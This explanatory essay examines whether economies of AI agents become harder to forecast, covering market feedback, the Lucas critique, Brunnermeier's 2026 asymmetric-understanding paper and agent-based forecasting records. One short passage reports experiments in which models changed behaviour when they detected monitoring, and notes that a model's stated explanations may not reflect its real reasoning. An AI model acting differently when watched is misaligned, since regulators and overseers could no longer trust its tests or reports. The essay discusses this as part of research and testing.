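It is hard to predict a market from the behaviour of a single agent. Hadfield and Koh warn that small differences in behaviour can grow large when agents react to each other. Suppose that after some bad news each shop's agent raises its price by 1, plus 0.9 for every 1 that the others add on average. Prices end up 10 higher, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the true response is 0.95, they end up 20 higher, so a forecast based on a laboratory estimate of 0.9 would predict only half the actual rise.

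Copying also weakens the averaging that makes totals predictable, just as correlated errors make a crowd of traders less accurate. Suppose a million households each spend 500 a week, give or take 50, and their spending varies independently. Average spending then typically varies by only 0.05. If the households use similar agents and the correlation between any two households' spending is 0.1, the average typically varies by about 16, or 3 per cent, and a fall of that size is enough to look like a recession.

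However, someone who had tested the shared model might predict the swing. If she knew that the model cut spending whenever headlines mentioned job losses, she could forecast the fall in spending from the headlines. Similar agents could therefore make the economy less steady but easier to predict for the few firms and officials with access to the model.

### Prices that already contain the forecast

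Better forecasting makes changes in asset prices harder to predict, because prices already reflect what traders expect. Suppose a contract will pay 120 if a tin mine closes this year and 80 if it stays open, and traders think the two equally likely. The contract costs 100. In June, a safety report will either raise the chance of closure to 75 per cent, taking the price to 110, or lower it to 25 per cent, taking the price to 90. These two price moves are equally likely, so the expected change before June is zero.

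The same reasoning works whenever the price equals the best forecast of the payoff. If traders expected to raise their forecast tomorrow, they would raise it today. Hence

expected price tomorrow = price today

Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015) showed that when traders properly anticipate prices, price changes are uncorrelated with earlier ones. A slightly more general version of the theorem allows prices to grow at a steady average rate, such as 5 per cent a year for shares.

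Now suppose an AI agent can read the mine's maintenance records in March and work out what the June report will conclude. If the news is bad for the mine, the agent buys until the price reaches 110, and the price doesn't move when the report comes out. A trader who planned to buy on the report is too late. Manufacturers are better off, though, because the higher price prompts them to look for substitutes three months earlier. Prices can therefore become more useful even as their changes become harder to predict.

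Real markets would fall short of this. The Grossman–Stiglitz argument implies that some profit has to remain for whoever reads the maintenance records. Samuelson's theorem also assumes that prices contain the best available forecast, and Shimao's model and Galanis's experiments both give reasons to doubt that AI traders would put everything they know into prices. As long as prices leave out some of that knowledge, anyone who can spot what is missing can predict some price changes.

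### The crowded bar

Forecasts can also fail because people act on them. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) gives an example based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that was unpleasant when crowded. Each of 100 people wants to go only if at most 60 turn up, and they decide separately. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because all 100 go if they expect 60 or fewer, and nobody goes if they expect more.

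Arthur gave each person several rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week", and had them follow whichever had worked best recently. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), he explains that if 70 per cent of these rules predicted attendance above 60 for some time, only about 30 people would come. That would discredit those rules and favour ones that predicted about 30. The working paper *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994) reports that the mix of beliefs settles down even though individual beliefs never do. Attendance in the simulation hovered around 60, so an outsider could forecast the average fairly well but not who would be there.

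A hundred copies of one AI agent might do much worse. If the copies see the same history and nothing in them is random, they all make the same choice, and the bar is either empty or packed.

They would do better to randomise. If a crowded evening is as bad as a quiet one is good, each agent going with probability 0.6 is roughly an equilibrium, and attendance is then usually between 50 and 70. Everyone could correctly share the forecast "about 60, give or take 10", so Arthur's statement that the problem has "no 'correct' expectational model" holds only for forecasts of a single number.

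Even an exact forecast can come true if people differ. Suppose their limits are spread evenly from 40 to 80. If the bar announces that 57 people will come, the 57 or so with higher limits turn up, and the forecast is right. If the agents were identical, no announced number would turn out to be right.

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the Minority Game in 1997, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. Players win by choosing the less popular of two sides, much as a trader gains by selling before everyone else does. Inflation forecasts, by contrast, often come true because people act on them. If every shop's agent expects prices to rise by 5 per cent and raises its shop's prices to match, the forecast comes true. A forecast of 2 per cent might come true in the same way.

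### When the policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship in past data can break down once a government tries to use it. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has moved up and down around 2 per cent, people expect 2 per cent, and unemployment has been 4 per cent in years when inflation was 4 per cent. A government might aim for 4 per cent inflation every year to create jobs, but people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to its usual 5 per cent. Economists usually address this problem, known as the Lucas critique, by modelling people's goals and the limits on what they can do, which should stay the same when policy changes.

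AI agents could make old data useless sooner. People may take years to change their expectations, whereas an agent can read the announcement and change its prices the same morning. The outcome may be no harder to predict, though, because with fast agents unemployment in the example goes straight back to 5, and the forecaster no longer has to guess how long people will take to adjust. But she does need to know what the agents are trying to achieve, and Hadfield and Koh think this knowledge is missing.

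### Asymmetric understanding

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, took this worry much further at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a problem in which people lack the concepts to make sense of what an AI agent is doing. This problem is deeper than the asymmetric information economists usually study, as in the simulated repair markets, where only the sellers knew which repair a buyer needed but both sides understood the question.

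He defines understanding relative to a question. Someone understands a phenomenon if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change their answer by more than a chosen tolerance. If the question is about a new policy, the answer must also hold under that policy. By this standard, doctors understood aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors kept prescribing it as before when scientists worked out its mechanism in 1971.

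Understanding is asymmetric when one side can predict how the other will respond to new situations, but the other side's best model of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier's main example is a move in the board game Go that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The asymmetry ended once the experts worked out why the move was good.

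Brunnermeier argues that AI agents might get ahead of people in markets because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including central bankers' speeches and minutes, and can discover strategies that no human has shown them. People can't translate what a neural network has learned into their own concepts. But opacity alone doesn't make understanding one-sided. An erratic program can be opaque to people without understanding them, and two AI traders can be equally opaque to each other.

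### From the price back to the news

Brunnermeier expects this asymmetry to make prices harder to read. Suppose a manager knows that traders push up her company's share price by 5 for every unit of good news. If the price rises by 10, she infers two units. But if AI traders push the price up by anything from 2 to 10 per unit, for reasons she can't see, the same rise could reflect anything from one unit to five. Brunnermeier's slides describe the price as a function of traders' information, and outsiders struggle to invert that function.

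Less sophisticated investors might then leave the market, which would make it less liquid. Those who stayed would hesitate to buy after a sudden fall, because they couldn't tell whether the price had fallen for a good reason. In Brunnermeier's account, prices that are hard to interpret therefore also become more erratic.

But the manager may not need to know how the traders think. If strong sales followed 80 of the last 100 large price rises, she can use the next rise to predict sales, as doctors used aspirin before they knew how it worked. Brunnermeier replies that AI agents, unlike aspirin, can change their behaviour and try to deceive people. The argument then depends on how quickly the link between prices and sales changes, which he doesn't estimate. Hayek's users of tin are less exposed to this problem than the manager, since they only have to respond to the higher price, without inferring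 its cause.

### Why the critique "bites twice"

Brunnermeier writes that the Lucas critique "bites twice" when AI agents act in the economy. The agents adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people, so relationships in past data become less stable. The usual remedy, modelling underlying goals, stops working because economists can't find the agents' goals among the numbers inside a neural network. The agents' behaviour may also shift when they are retrained, receive new instructions or expect that someone is watching.

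Suppose a government taxes sugar. A bakery's agent could raise its prices, shrink its cakes or change the recipe, and the owner might rewrite the agent's instructions the same day. To predict the effect, the finance ministry would need to know what the agent is pursuing, how owners will adjust their agents, and which model each bakery will be using. Economists can't see into a human baker's mind either, but Brunnermeier points out that long experience has taught them how much detail about people a given question requires, and they have no such experience with AI agents.

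The loss of the remedy is more serious than the faster adaptation, which matters less than it seems for the reason given in the unemployment example. Brunnermeier accepts that economists could still model agents by recording their responses to different inputs, and could run stress tests across several systems. He warns only that a model fitted under one policy may fail under the next.

### Blunter rules and a market for people

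Brunnermeier expects central banks to be at a disadvantage against traders' AI agents. The agents would know how a central bank tends to react, but the bank would not know how the market would react to it. He therefore thinks finely tuned rules would do badly, since the agents could exploit every detail.

Suppose a central bank always buys bonds when their price drops below a certain level. A fund can spend 80 million pushing the price past that level and make 100 million when the bank steps in, a profit of 20 million. Keeping the level secret wouldn't help for long, because agents could infer it from the bank's past behaviour. If the bank stepped in only 70 per cent of the time, at random, the fund would lose 10 million on average. Brunnermeier therefore favours simple, strict rules, with any remaining uncertainty coming from real randomness within limits that the bank announces.

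He admits that simple rules treat good and bad risks alike, so a careful bank might have to hold as much capital as a reckless one. Randomness would also make it harder for honest investors to know whether the central bank will support the bond market.

He would also divide financial markets into a fast venue for AI traders and a slower one for people. If the fast venue broke down, trading could continue in the slower one. The division would also make it more realistic to switch off AI traders in an emergency, because without a working human market, switching them off would remove most of the firms willing to buy and sell. In normal times, though, each venue would have fewer traders than a single market. The slower venue would also have to keep out people secretly using agents, who could make large profits.

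Two further proposals would give the authorities more power. Central banks could act on the economy directly, for example by steering credit, instead of relying on markets to pass on changes in interest rates. Supervisors would have a more capable AI model than any that developers released to the public, though Brunnermeier does not explain how they would get one.

Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the symposium were interested but mostly had more immediate concerns. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers that "frame stark alternatives" can help the discussion.

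### What Brunnermeier argues and what he assumes

Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative, says he is describing an extreme scenario, and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks. The paper mostly argues about what would follow if asymmetric understanding arose, and much of that argument is sound. If people can't work out how agents respond to news, and can't rely on a stable pattern in past prices either, they will learn less from prices. They will also forecast a policy's effects badly if they can't work out how agents respond to it.

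He offers less support for the condition that AI agents will understand people and central banks much better than people and central banks understand them, and that this advantage will last. The Go example concerns one move in a game with fixed rules, and experts soon understood the move. The paper reports no experiment in which AI agents predicted a central bank better than the bank predicted them.

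The economist Raghuram Rajan challenged this assumption at the same symposium. In his *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, he asks whether people are any easier to explain than AI. Lenders already deal with borrowers they can't fully understand by demanding collateral. He also doubts that the contest would be between humans and AI, since both sides would have AI. Brunnermeier holds that traders would keep their advantage even if the central bank used AI too, but he gives little argument for this. A central bank could buy many of the same models and test its announcements on them, although it would not have the traders' private instructions or data.

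Rajan suggested that the greatest danger might instead be AI systems all acting alike. To see how likely that was, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three clearly different verses. This is weak evidence against the danger, because models that write differently might still sell the same shares on the same day.

### What tests could settle

Behavioural experiments could test the main assumption in both directions. Researchers could let AI agents trade in a simulated market under one interest-rate rule, ask economists to predict how the agents would respond to a different rule, and then introduce it. They could also ask the agents to predict what human central bankers would do in a new situation. If the agents' predictions were good and the economists' were consistently wrong, the asymmetry would be real, at least in that market. Repeating the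 first test with human traders would show whether people are any easier to predict, which was Rajan's question.

Agents may behave differently when they detect a test, which would complicate prediction. Brunnermeier cites experiments from 2024 in which models changed their behaviour when they saw signs of monitoring. The researchers designed the experiments to provoke this, so the results don't show how common it is. But an agent that trades cautiously in a regulator's simulation might not do so with real money.

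Interpretability research, which tries to find out what happens inside a model, could help with this. An agent can explain a trade in writing, but Brunnermeier points out that the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe what caused the decision. Researchers could look for the part of the network that seems to represent expected inflation, change it, and see whether the agent's trades change accordingly. If the same part guided its trades under many policies, economists would have something like the stable foundation that the Lucas critique calls for. Researchers could also check whether the agent had recognised the simulation as a test.

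As with joint tests of trading agents, the results would go out of date when the models changed. Brunnermeier contrasts this with a drug, which stays the same after its trials. The ministry could test its sugar tax on the agents that bakeries use in March, but by the time the tax took effect, many of those agents might be running a different model.

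## How well can agent-based models and AI forecasters predict an economy?

Agent-based models forecast output and inflation about as well as standard economic models do, although neither kind is very accurate more than a year ahead. AI systems now forecast current events about as well as the best human forecasters. But these records come from an economy that people still run, so they are weak evidence of how predictable an economy of AI agents would be.

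### How an agent-based model works

An agent-based model simulates an economy's behaviour through the interactions of many actors who follow specified or learned rules. Gode and Sunder's market of random traders was a very small example. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of Austria with an actor for every business and for each of almost 9 million people.

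The model advances one quarter at a time. Suppose one of its firms is a bakery that sold 1,000 loaves last quarter and has none left over.

1. The bakery forecasts national growth and inflation with a simple formula fitted to past figures. It expects growth of 1 per cent, so it plans to bake 1,010 loaves.
2. It applies for a loan if it needs one, and looks for workers. The computer goes through the firms in random order, so an unlucky bakery may find that others have hired everyone suitable.
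3. It bakes as many loaves as its plan, workers, ingredients and ovens allow, whichever is lowest. If it has flour for only 980, it bakes 980.
4. Customers visit firms at random, but are more likely to visit large firms and cheap ones. They buy until they reach their budget or the shops run out.
5. Everyone's accounts are brought up to date. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, which costs its workers their wages and its bank the loan.

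The computer then adds up the value all the firms produced to get gross domestic product (GDP). Random shocks, for example to exports, make every run different, so Poledna and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each forecast.

Before running the model, the researchers calibrate it by choosing numbers that make it start out like the real economy. They take the number of people from the census and the inputs for each product from tables of what each industry buys from the others. Households in the model spend 94 per cent of their income on consumption because that matches Austria's national accounts.

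Central banks mostly use a different kind of model, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE). Its households and firms choose the best plan they can, and they usually know how the model economy works. Economists solve for the path on which all these plans are consistent with each other, typically using an approximation that is accurate only near the economy's normal state. In a DSGE model, the price of flour usually adjusts until bakeries can buy all they want at that price, whereas in the Austrian model a bakery can run short while a mill elsewhere has flour it can't sell. One bankruptcy in the Austrian model can also cause others, an effect that the usual DSGE approximation tends to understate.

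### The Santa Fe stock market

The actors' rules can also change during a simulation. In 1997 Brian Arthur, John Holland and three colleagues described an artificial stock market, built at the Santa Fe Institute, in which traders kept revising how they forecast prices. The 25 traders each divided their money between a safe bond and a share with a fluctuating dividend. Each had 100 forecasting rules, such as "if the price is above its recent average, expect it to keep rising", and relied on the applicable rules that had been most accurate. As in Arthur's El Farol problem, a rule's accuracy depended on which rules everyone else was using.

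The computer periodically replaced each trader's worst rules with new ones, made by combining or altering better ones. When it did this about once every 1,000 periods, prices stayed close to what fully rational traders would pay. When it did this about every 250 periods, the market had bubbles and crashes, and large price swings came in clusters, as they do in real markets.

The speed of revision matters, for example, when a rule predicts that rising prices will keep rising. If only one of the 25 traders adopts it, his buying hardly moves the price, and the rule proves wrong over a long trial. Most such rules fail before many traders hold them if traders revise their rules slowly, but if they revise quickly, ten traders may try similar rules at once after a lucky run. Their buying pushes the price up, so the rules look accurate and survive until the buyers run out of money or the dividend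 is lower than expected.

AI agents that revise their strategies every day might therefore make prices less stable, but it's unclear how many real days 250 periods in the model represent. Norman Ehrentreich later found that the original software was biased towards creating rules that depended on market conditions, which may have exaggerated the amount of trend-following.

### The forecasting record

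Models like the Santa Fe market explain patterns such as bubbles, but they aren't built to forecast next year's GDP. The standard models built for this forecast fairly poorly. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that DSGE models are no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks beyond one quarter, and that the OECD's forecasts miss by about 1.5 percentage points.

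Poledna and colleagues started their model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and forecast up to three years ahead. They compared it with a DSGE model and three statistical models. The simplest, an autoregression, predicts growth from its own last value. A vector autoregression uses the last values of several series, such as exports and interest rates, and an error-correction model also assumes that some of these series return to a stable long-run relationship. The table, calculated from their results, shows the typical error in forecasts of Austria's GDP as a percentage of GDP.

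| Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| Error-correction | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |

The agent-based model was about as accurate as the DSGE model and the simple autoregression. The vector autoregression did much worse at long horizons, but there were so few independent three-year periods that even its large gap from the agent-based model could be due to chance. The error-correction model, which doesn't simulate individual firms or households, had the smallest errors at every horizon.

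The model probably tied with the autoregression because its simulated firms also use an autoregression to forecast growth. They plan their production accordingly, so the simulated economy tends to grow as they expect. Matching standard models was still an achievement, because earlier agent-based models of whole economies had mostly reproduced only general patterns such as booms and busts.

The Austrian model can also forecast individual industries, which a single equation for GDP can't do. It predicted construction better than a vector autoregression did, but after three years its error for real estate was almost four times the vector autoregression's. The researchers explain that official figures for that industry depend heavily on how statisticians estimate rents. The test also used revised data that forecasters at the time would not have had.

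### Other countries and the 2008 crisis

Later models have mixed but encouraging results. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues added a housing market and more varied households, and tested their model on 38 countries in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024). Its GDP forecast errors were 38 to 63 per cent smaller than those of an autoregression, depending on the horizon and calibration method. The Austrian model did 3 to 12 per cent worse than the autoregression on the same countries.

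Much of the improvement may come from calibration, because Wiese and colleagues adjusted the seven numbers that seemed to matter most for forecasting. In all 38 countries, the best settings made firms ignore their own recent growth and costs and rely on forecasts for their industry or the whole economy. This fits poorly with the argument that agent-based models forecast well because they capture differences between firms.

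The Bank of Canada has adopted a Canadian version of the agent-based model alongside its other models. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model* (Poledna and Kaniovski, 2026) shows that the agent-based model's errors in forecasting GDP a year ahead were 17 per cent smaller than a vector autoregression's, while those of the bank's main DSGE model were 73 per cent larger than the vector autoregression's. But the agent-based model was much worse than the vector autoregression at predicting household consumption in the next quarter. An Italian version forecast only about as well as basic statistical models, according to *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025).

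Agent-based models might be more useful in a crisis, when one failure leads to another. *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (Hommes and Poledna, 2023) simulates the euro area, where firms borrow against their assets. When the assets lose value, firms can borrow less, so they invest less and their suppliers lose sales. Starting from data for the end of 2006, the model produced a recession at around the right time without any outside shock. This recession was milder than the real one, but it was about as deep when the researchers included the actual fall in exports.

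A forecaster in 2006 would not have known about that fall. Hommes and Poledna also built the model after the crisis, with features that economists wanted because of it. Predicting the next recession, without also predicting several that never came, would be much stronger evidence.

*The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the following year's growth using only one table of trade between industries. Over nine years, its average error for Austria was 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.91 for the Austrian research institute WIFO and 1.15 for the European Commission. Without the crisis years, its error was 0.42, slightly lower than WIFO's 0.48, but forecasters can't know in advance which years to exclude.

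### When the firms learn

In most of these models, the actors follow rules that economists wrote. *Simulating the economic impact of rationality through reinforcement learning and agent-based modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens as firms that learn to maximise profit replace firms that follow simple rules. Its "Rational macro ABM" has 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 makers of consumer goods. Between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms set their prices and output using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments.

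The learning firms found three strategies. When each customer compared only two or three shops, a single learner produced very little and charged a very high price, because some customers always had no better option. When customers compared more shops, it undercut its rivals slightly and sold a lot, a strategy the researchers call dumping. When several learners shared one table of estimates, dumping stopped working, and they all charged about the market price and produced moderate amounts.

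Total output was higher with any number of learners than with none. Whether GDP became more or less stable depended on the strategy. With one or two learners, dumping drove rule-following firms into bankruptcy and GDP fluctuated more than in the original model. With three or more learners sharing a table, it fluctuated less. When households suddenly wanted to spend more, an economy with seven such learners met the extra demand faster and with less inflation.

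Firms that share a table resemble firms that all use the same AI model. In this simulation, their similarity made the economy steadier because they competed away the profits from dumping. Firms with separate tables split into groups with different strategies, earned more and made the economy less stable. In financial markets, the usual worry is that identical agents reduce stability. The two cases probably differ because a baker who copies a rival's low price limits the rival's profit, whereas an investor who copies another's sale pushes the price down further.

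These results may not hold under full participation. At most a fifth of the consumer-goods firms learned, and the workers, banks and machinery makers never did. Part of the learners' success came from exploiting firms that followed a crude fixed rule, and an economy in which everyone learned would have no such firms. Brusatin and colleagues also measured how much GDP fluctuated, not how hard it was to forecast. GDP that rose and fell by 5 per cent in alternate years would be unstable but perfectly predictable.

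### Simulated economies of LLMs

Other researchers use LLMs as the actors. *EconAI* (2026) gives two reasons: economists have to adjust handwritten rules for each new setting, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and computing. An LLM can instead take a description of a 40-year-old nurse facing rising prices and output how much the nurse would work and spend.

In 2024 Nian Li and colleagues published EconAgent, one of the best-known simulations of this kind. A hundred agents running on GPT-3.5 made such decisions every month for 20 simulated years. To validate it, the researchers checked whether inflation and unemployment looked realistic and whether two familiar patterns appeared: the Phillips curve, which links high unemployment with low inflation, and Okun's law, which links rising unemployment with slower growth. EconAgent reproduced both, and did better than older models with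 handwritten or learned rules.

This is weak evidence that the simulation could forecast a real economy. Poledna and colleagues point out that a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any pattern, so they tested theirs on actual forecasts. LLMs are also trained on many descriptions of the Phillips curve and may simply be reproducing them. Asking an LLM to simulate 2008 has the same problem, because its training data may include what happened. The fairest test is to publish forecasts before the events, preferably from several models and with several sets of instructions.

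Computing cost is another limit. If every person in the Austrian model were an LLM that made one decision a quarter, a three-year forecast with 500 runs would need more than 50 billion decisions. Using one agent for every thousand people would cut this to about 50 million but lose many of the differences between people.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to agent-based models is that they have too many free parameters. An agent can be perfectly rational in only one way but can fall short in countless ways, a problem the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980. If a researcher can choose how each agent makes mistakes, a good fit to past data is only weak evidence that the model is right.

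Poledna and colleagues answer the charge that the models can fit anything by taking most numbers directly from official statistics and making the actors learn the best simple forecasting formula. Wiese and colleagues let seven numbers vary, but used a statistical comparison that penalises needless flexibility. On that comparison, their model did better than the Austrian one in about 65 per cent of cases. These are good answers to the charge, but they don't answer the Lucas critique, because a household that spends 94 per cent of its income today might spend less under a new tax.

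With LLMs, the researcher no longer chooses a number for how cautious a household is, but does choose the model and the wording of its instructions. Both choices can change the results a great deal, as they did in Ouyang and Sui's stock market. This is a serious defect if the simulation is supposed to represent people, but if it represents an economy where AI agents make the decisions, the effect of instructions is part of what economists need to know.

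All the forecasting tests described here also used data from human economies. When a model predicts Austria's GDP well, we learn that its rules are good enough for Austrian firms and households as they are now. Nobody has comparable data from an economy of AI agents. Researchers could put copies of the agents into a simulation, but they would still have to guess what instructions the agents' owners would give and how often the underlying AI models would change.

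Daneke (2020), in *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus*, argues that the underlying problem is how economists think. He wants them to treat the economy as a complex adaptive system, in which actors keep adapting to one another and may never reach equilibrium. In his view, mainstream economists borrow tools from complexity research without changing their basic assumptions, and AI will make this worse. Machine learning can predict without explaining, so economists may feel less need for better theories.

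The Santa Fe market supports part of his case, since bubbles arose there from traders adapting to each other. The forecasting record supports it less. Agent-based models can forecast GDP without assuming that people are rational, but in Austria they did no better than models that assume it. Many people who build agent-based models present them as a complement to DSGE models. Economists might also need both approaches for machines, if a single bidding agent behaves almost rationally in an auction but a thousand such agents together produce a bubble.

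### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can also forecast the economy directly, without simulating anyone. For example, it can read news and statistics and estimate the probability that inflation will exceed 3 per cent. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and another AI system came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

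Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but it had been 20 points a year before that. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome a 70 per cent chance when a rival gives it 57 per cent, while a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 70 per cent when the rival gives it 69.8 per cent.

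The questions in forecasting contests are about events that haven't happened yet, so the AI systems can't have memorised the answers. This makes the contests better evidence of forecasting skill than simulations of past recessions. But the contests cover many subjects besides economics, and most questions are settled within months, so they don't show that AI can predict GDP three years ahead.

Galanis cites a 2026 study by Diercks and colleagues, which found that prices on the prediction market Kalshi forecast official inflation and GDP figures at least as accurately as professional forecasters did. The month or quarter these figures describe is usually over before they come out, so predicting them shortly beforehand mostly means piecing together available evidence, which is easier than foreseeing a recession. Traders can also read the professionals' forecasts before they trade.

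### Why good forecasters need not make a predictable economy

A forecasting contest shows who is better, and the winner may still be far from the truth. Suppose forecasts of next year's growth are typically wrong by 1.5 percentage points. Part of the error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, and part from poor use of the available evidence. If these parts are independent, they combine as

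total error = √(unforeseeable part² + avoidable part²)

If the unforeseeable part of the error is 1.4 and the avoidable part is 0.5, the total is about 1.5. An AI that used the evidence perfectly would remove the avoidable part, but its forecasts would still typically be wrong by 1.4. Reducing the error from 1.5 to 1.4 would easily win the contest, but a finance ministry would hardly notice the improvement.

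The unforeseeable part can also change once the forecasters run the economy. A Metaculus contestant who expects a recession normally does nothing to cause or prevent one, but an agent that manages a firm cuts orders, and its suppliers' agents react to the cut. If these reactions raise the unforeseeable part from 1.4 to 1.8, even a perfect forecaster does worse than today's forecasters. In the fast version of the Santa Fe market, the traders' attempts to forecast better made prices more erratic.

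AI agents could also make the unforeseeable part smaller. If bakeries' agents foresee a fall in demand, they can cut their flour orders early, so the mills avoid a sudden collapse in sales. If this lowers the unforeseeable part to 1.0, even a forecaster with ordinary skill can predict the economy more accurately. The quick response to extra spending in Brusatin and colleagues' simulation suggests that this is possible.

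Economists could test which effect is larger by extending that simulation. They could raise the share of learning firms from none to all, let workers and banks learn too, and have the same outside forecaster predict GDP each time. They would have to retrain the forecaster on each new economy, or the test would only show that old data had stopped being useful.
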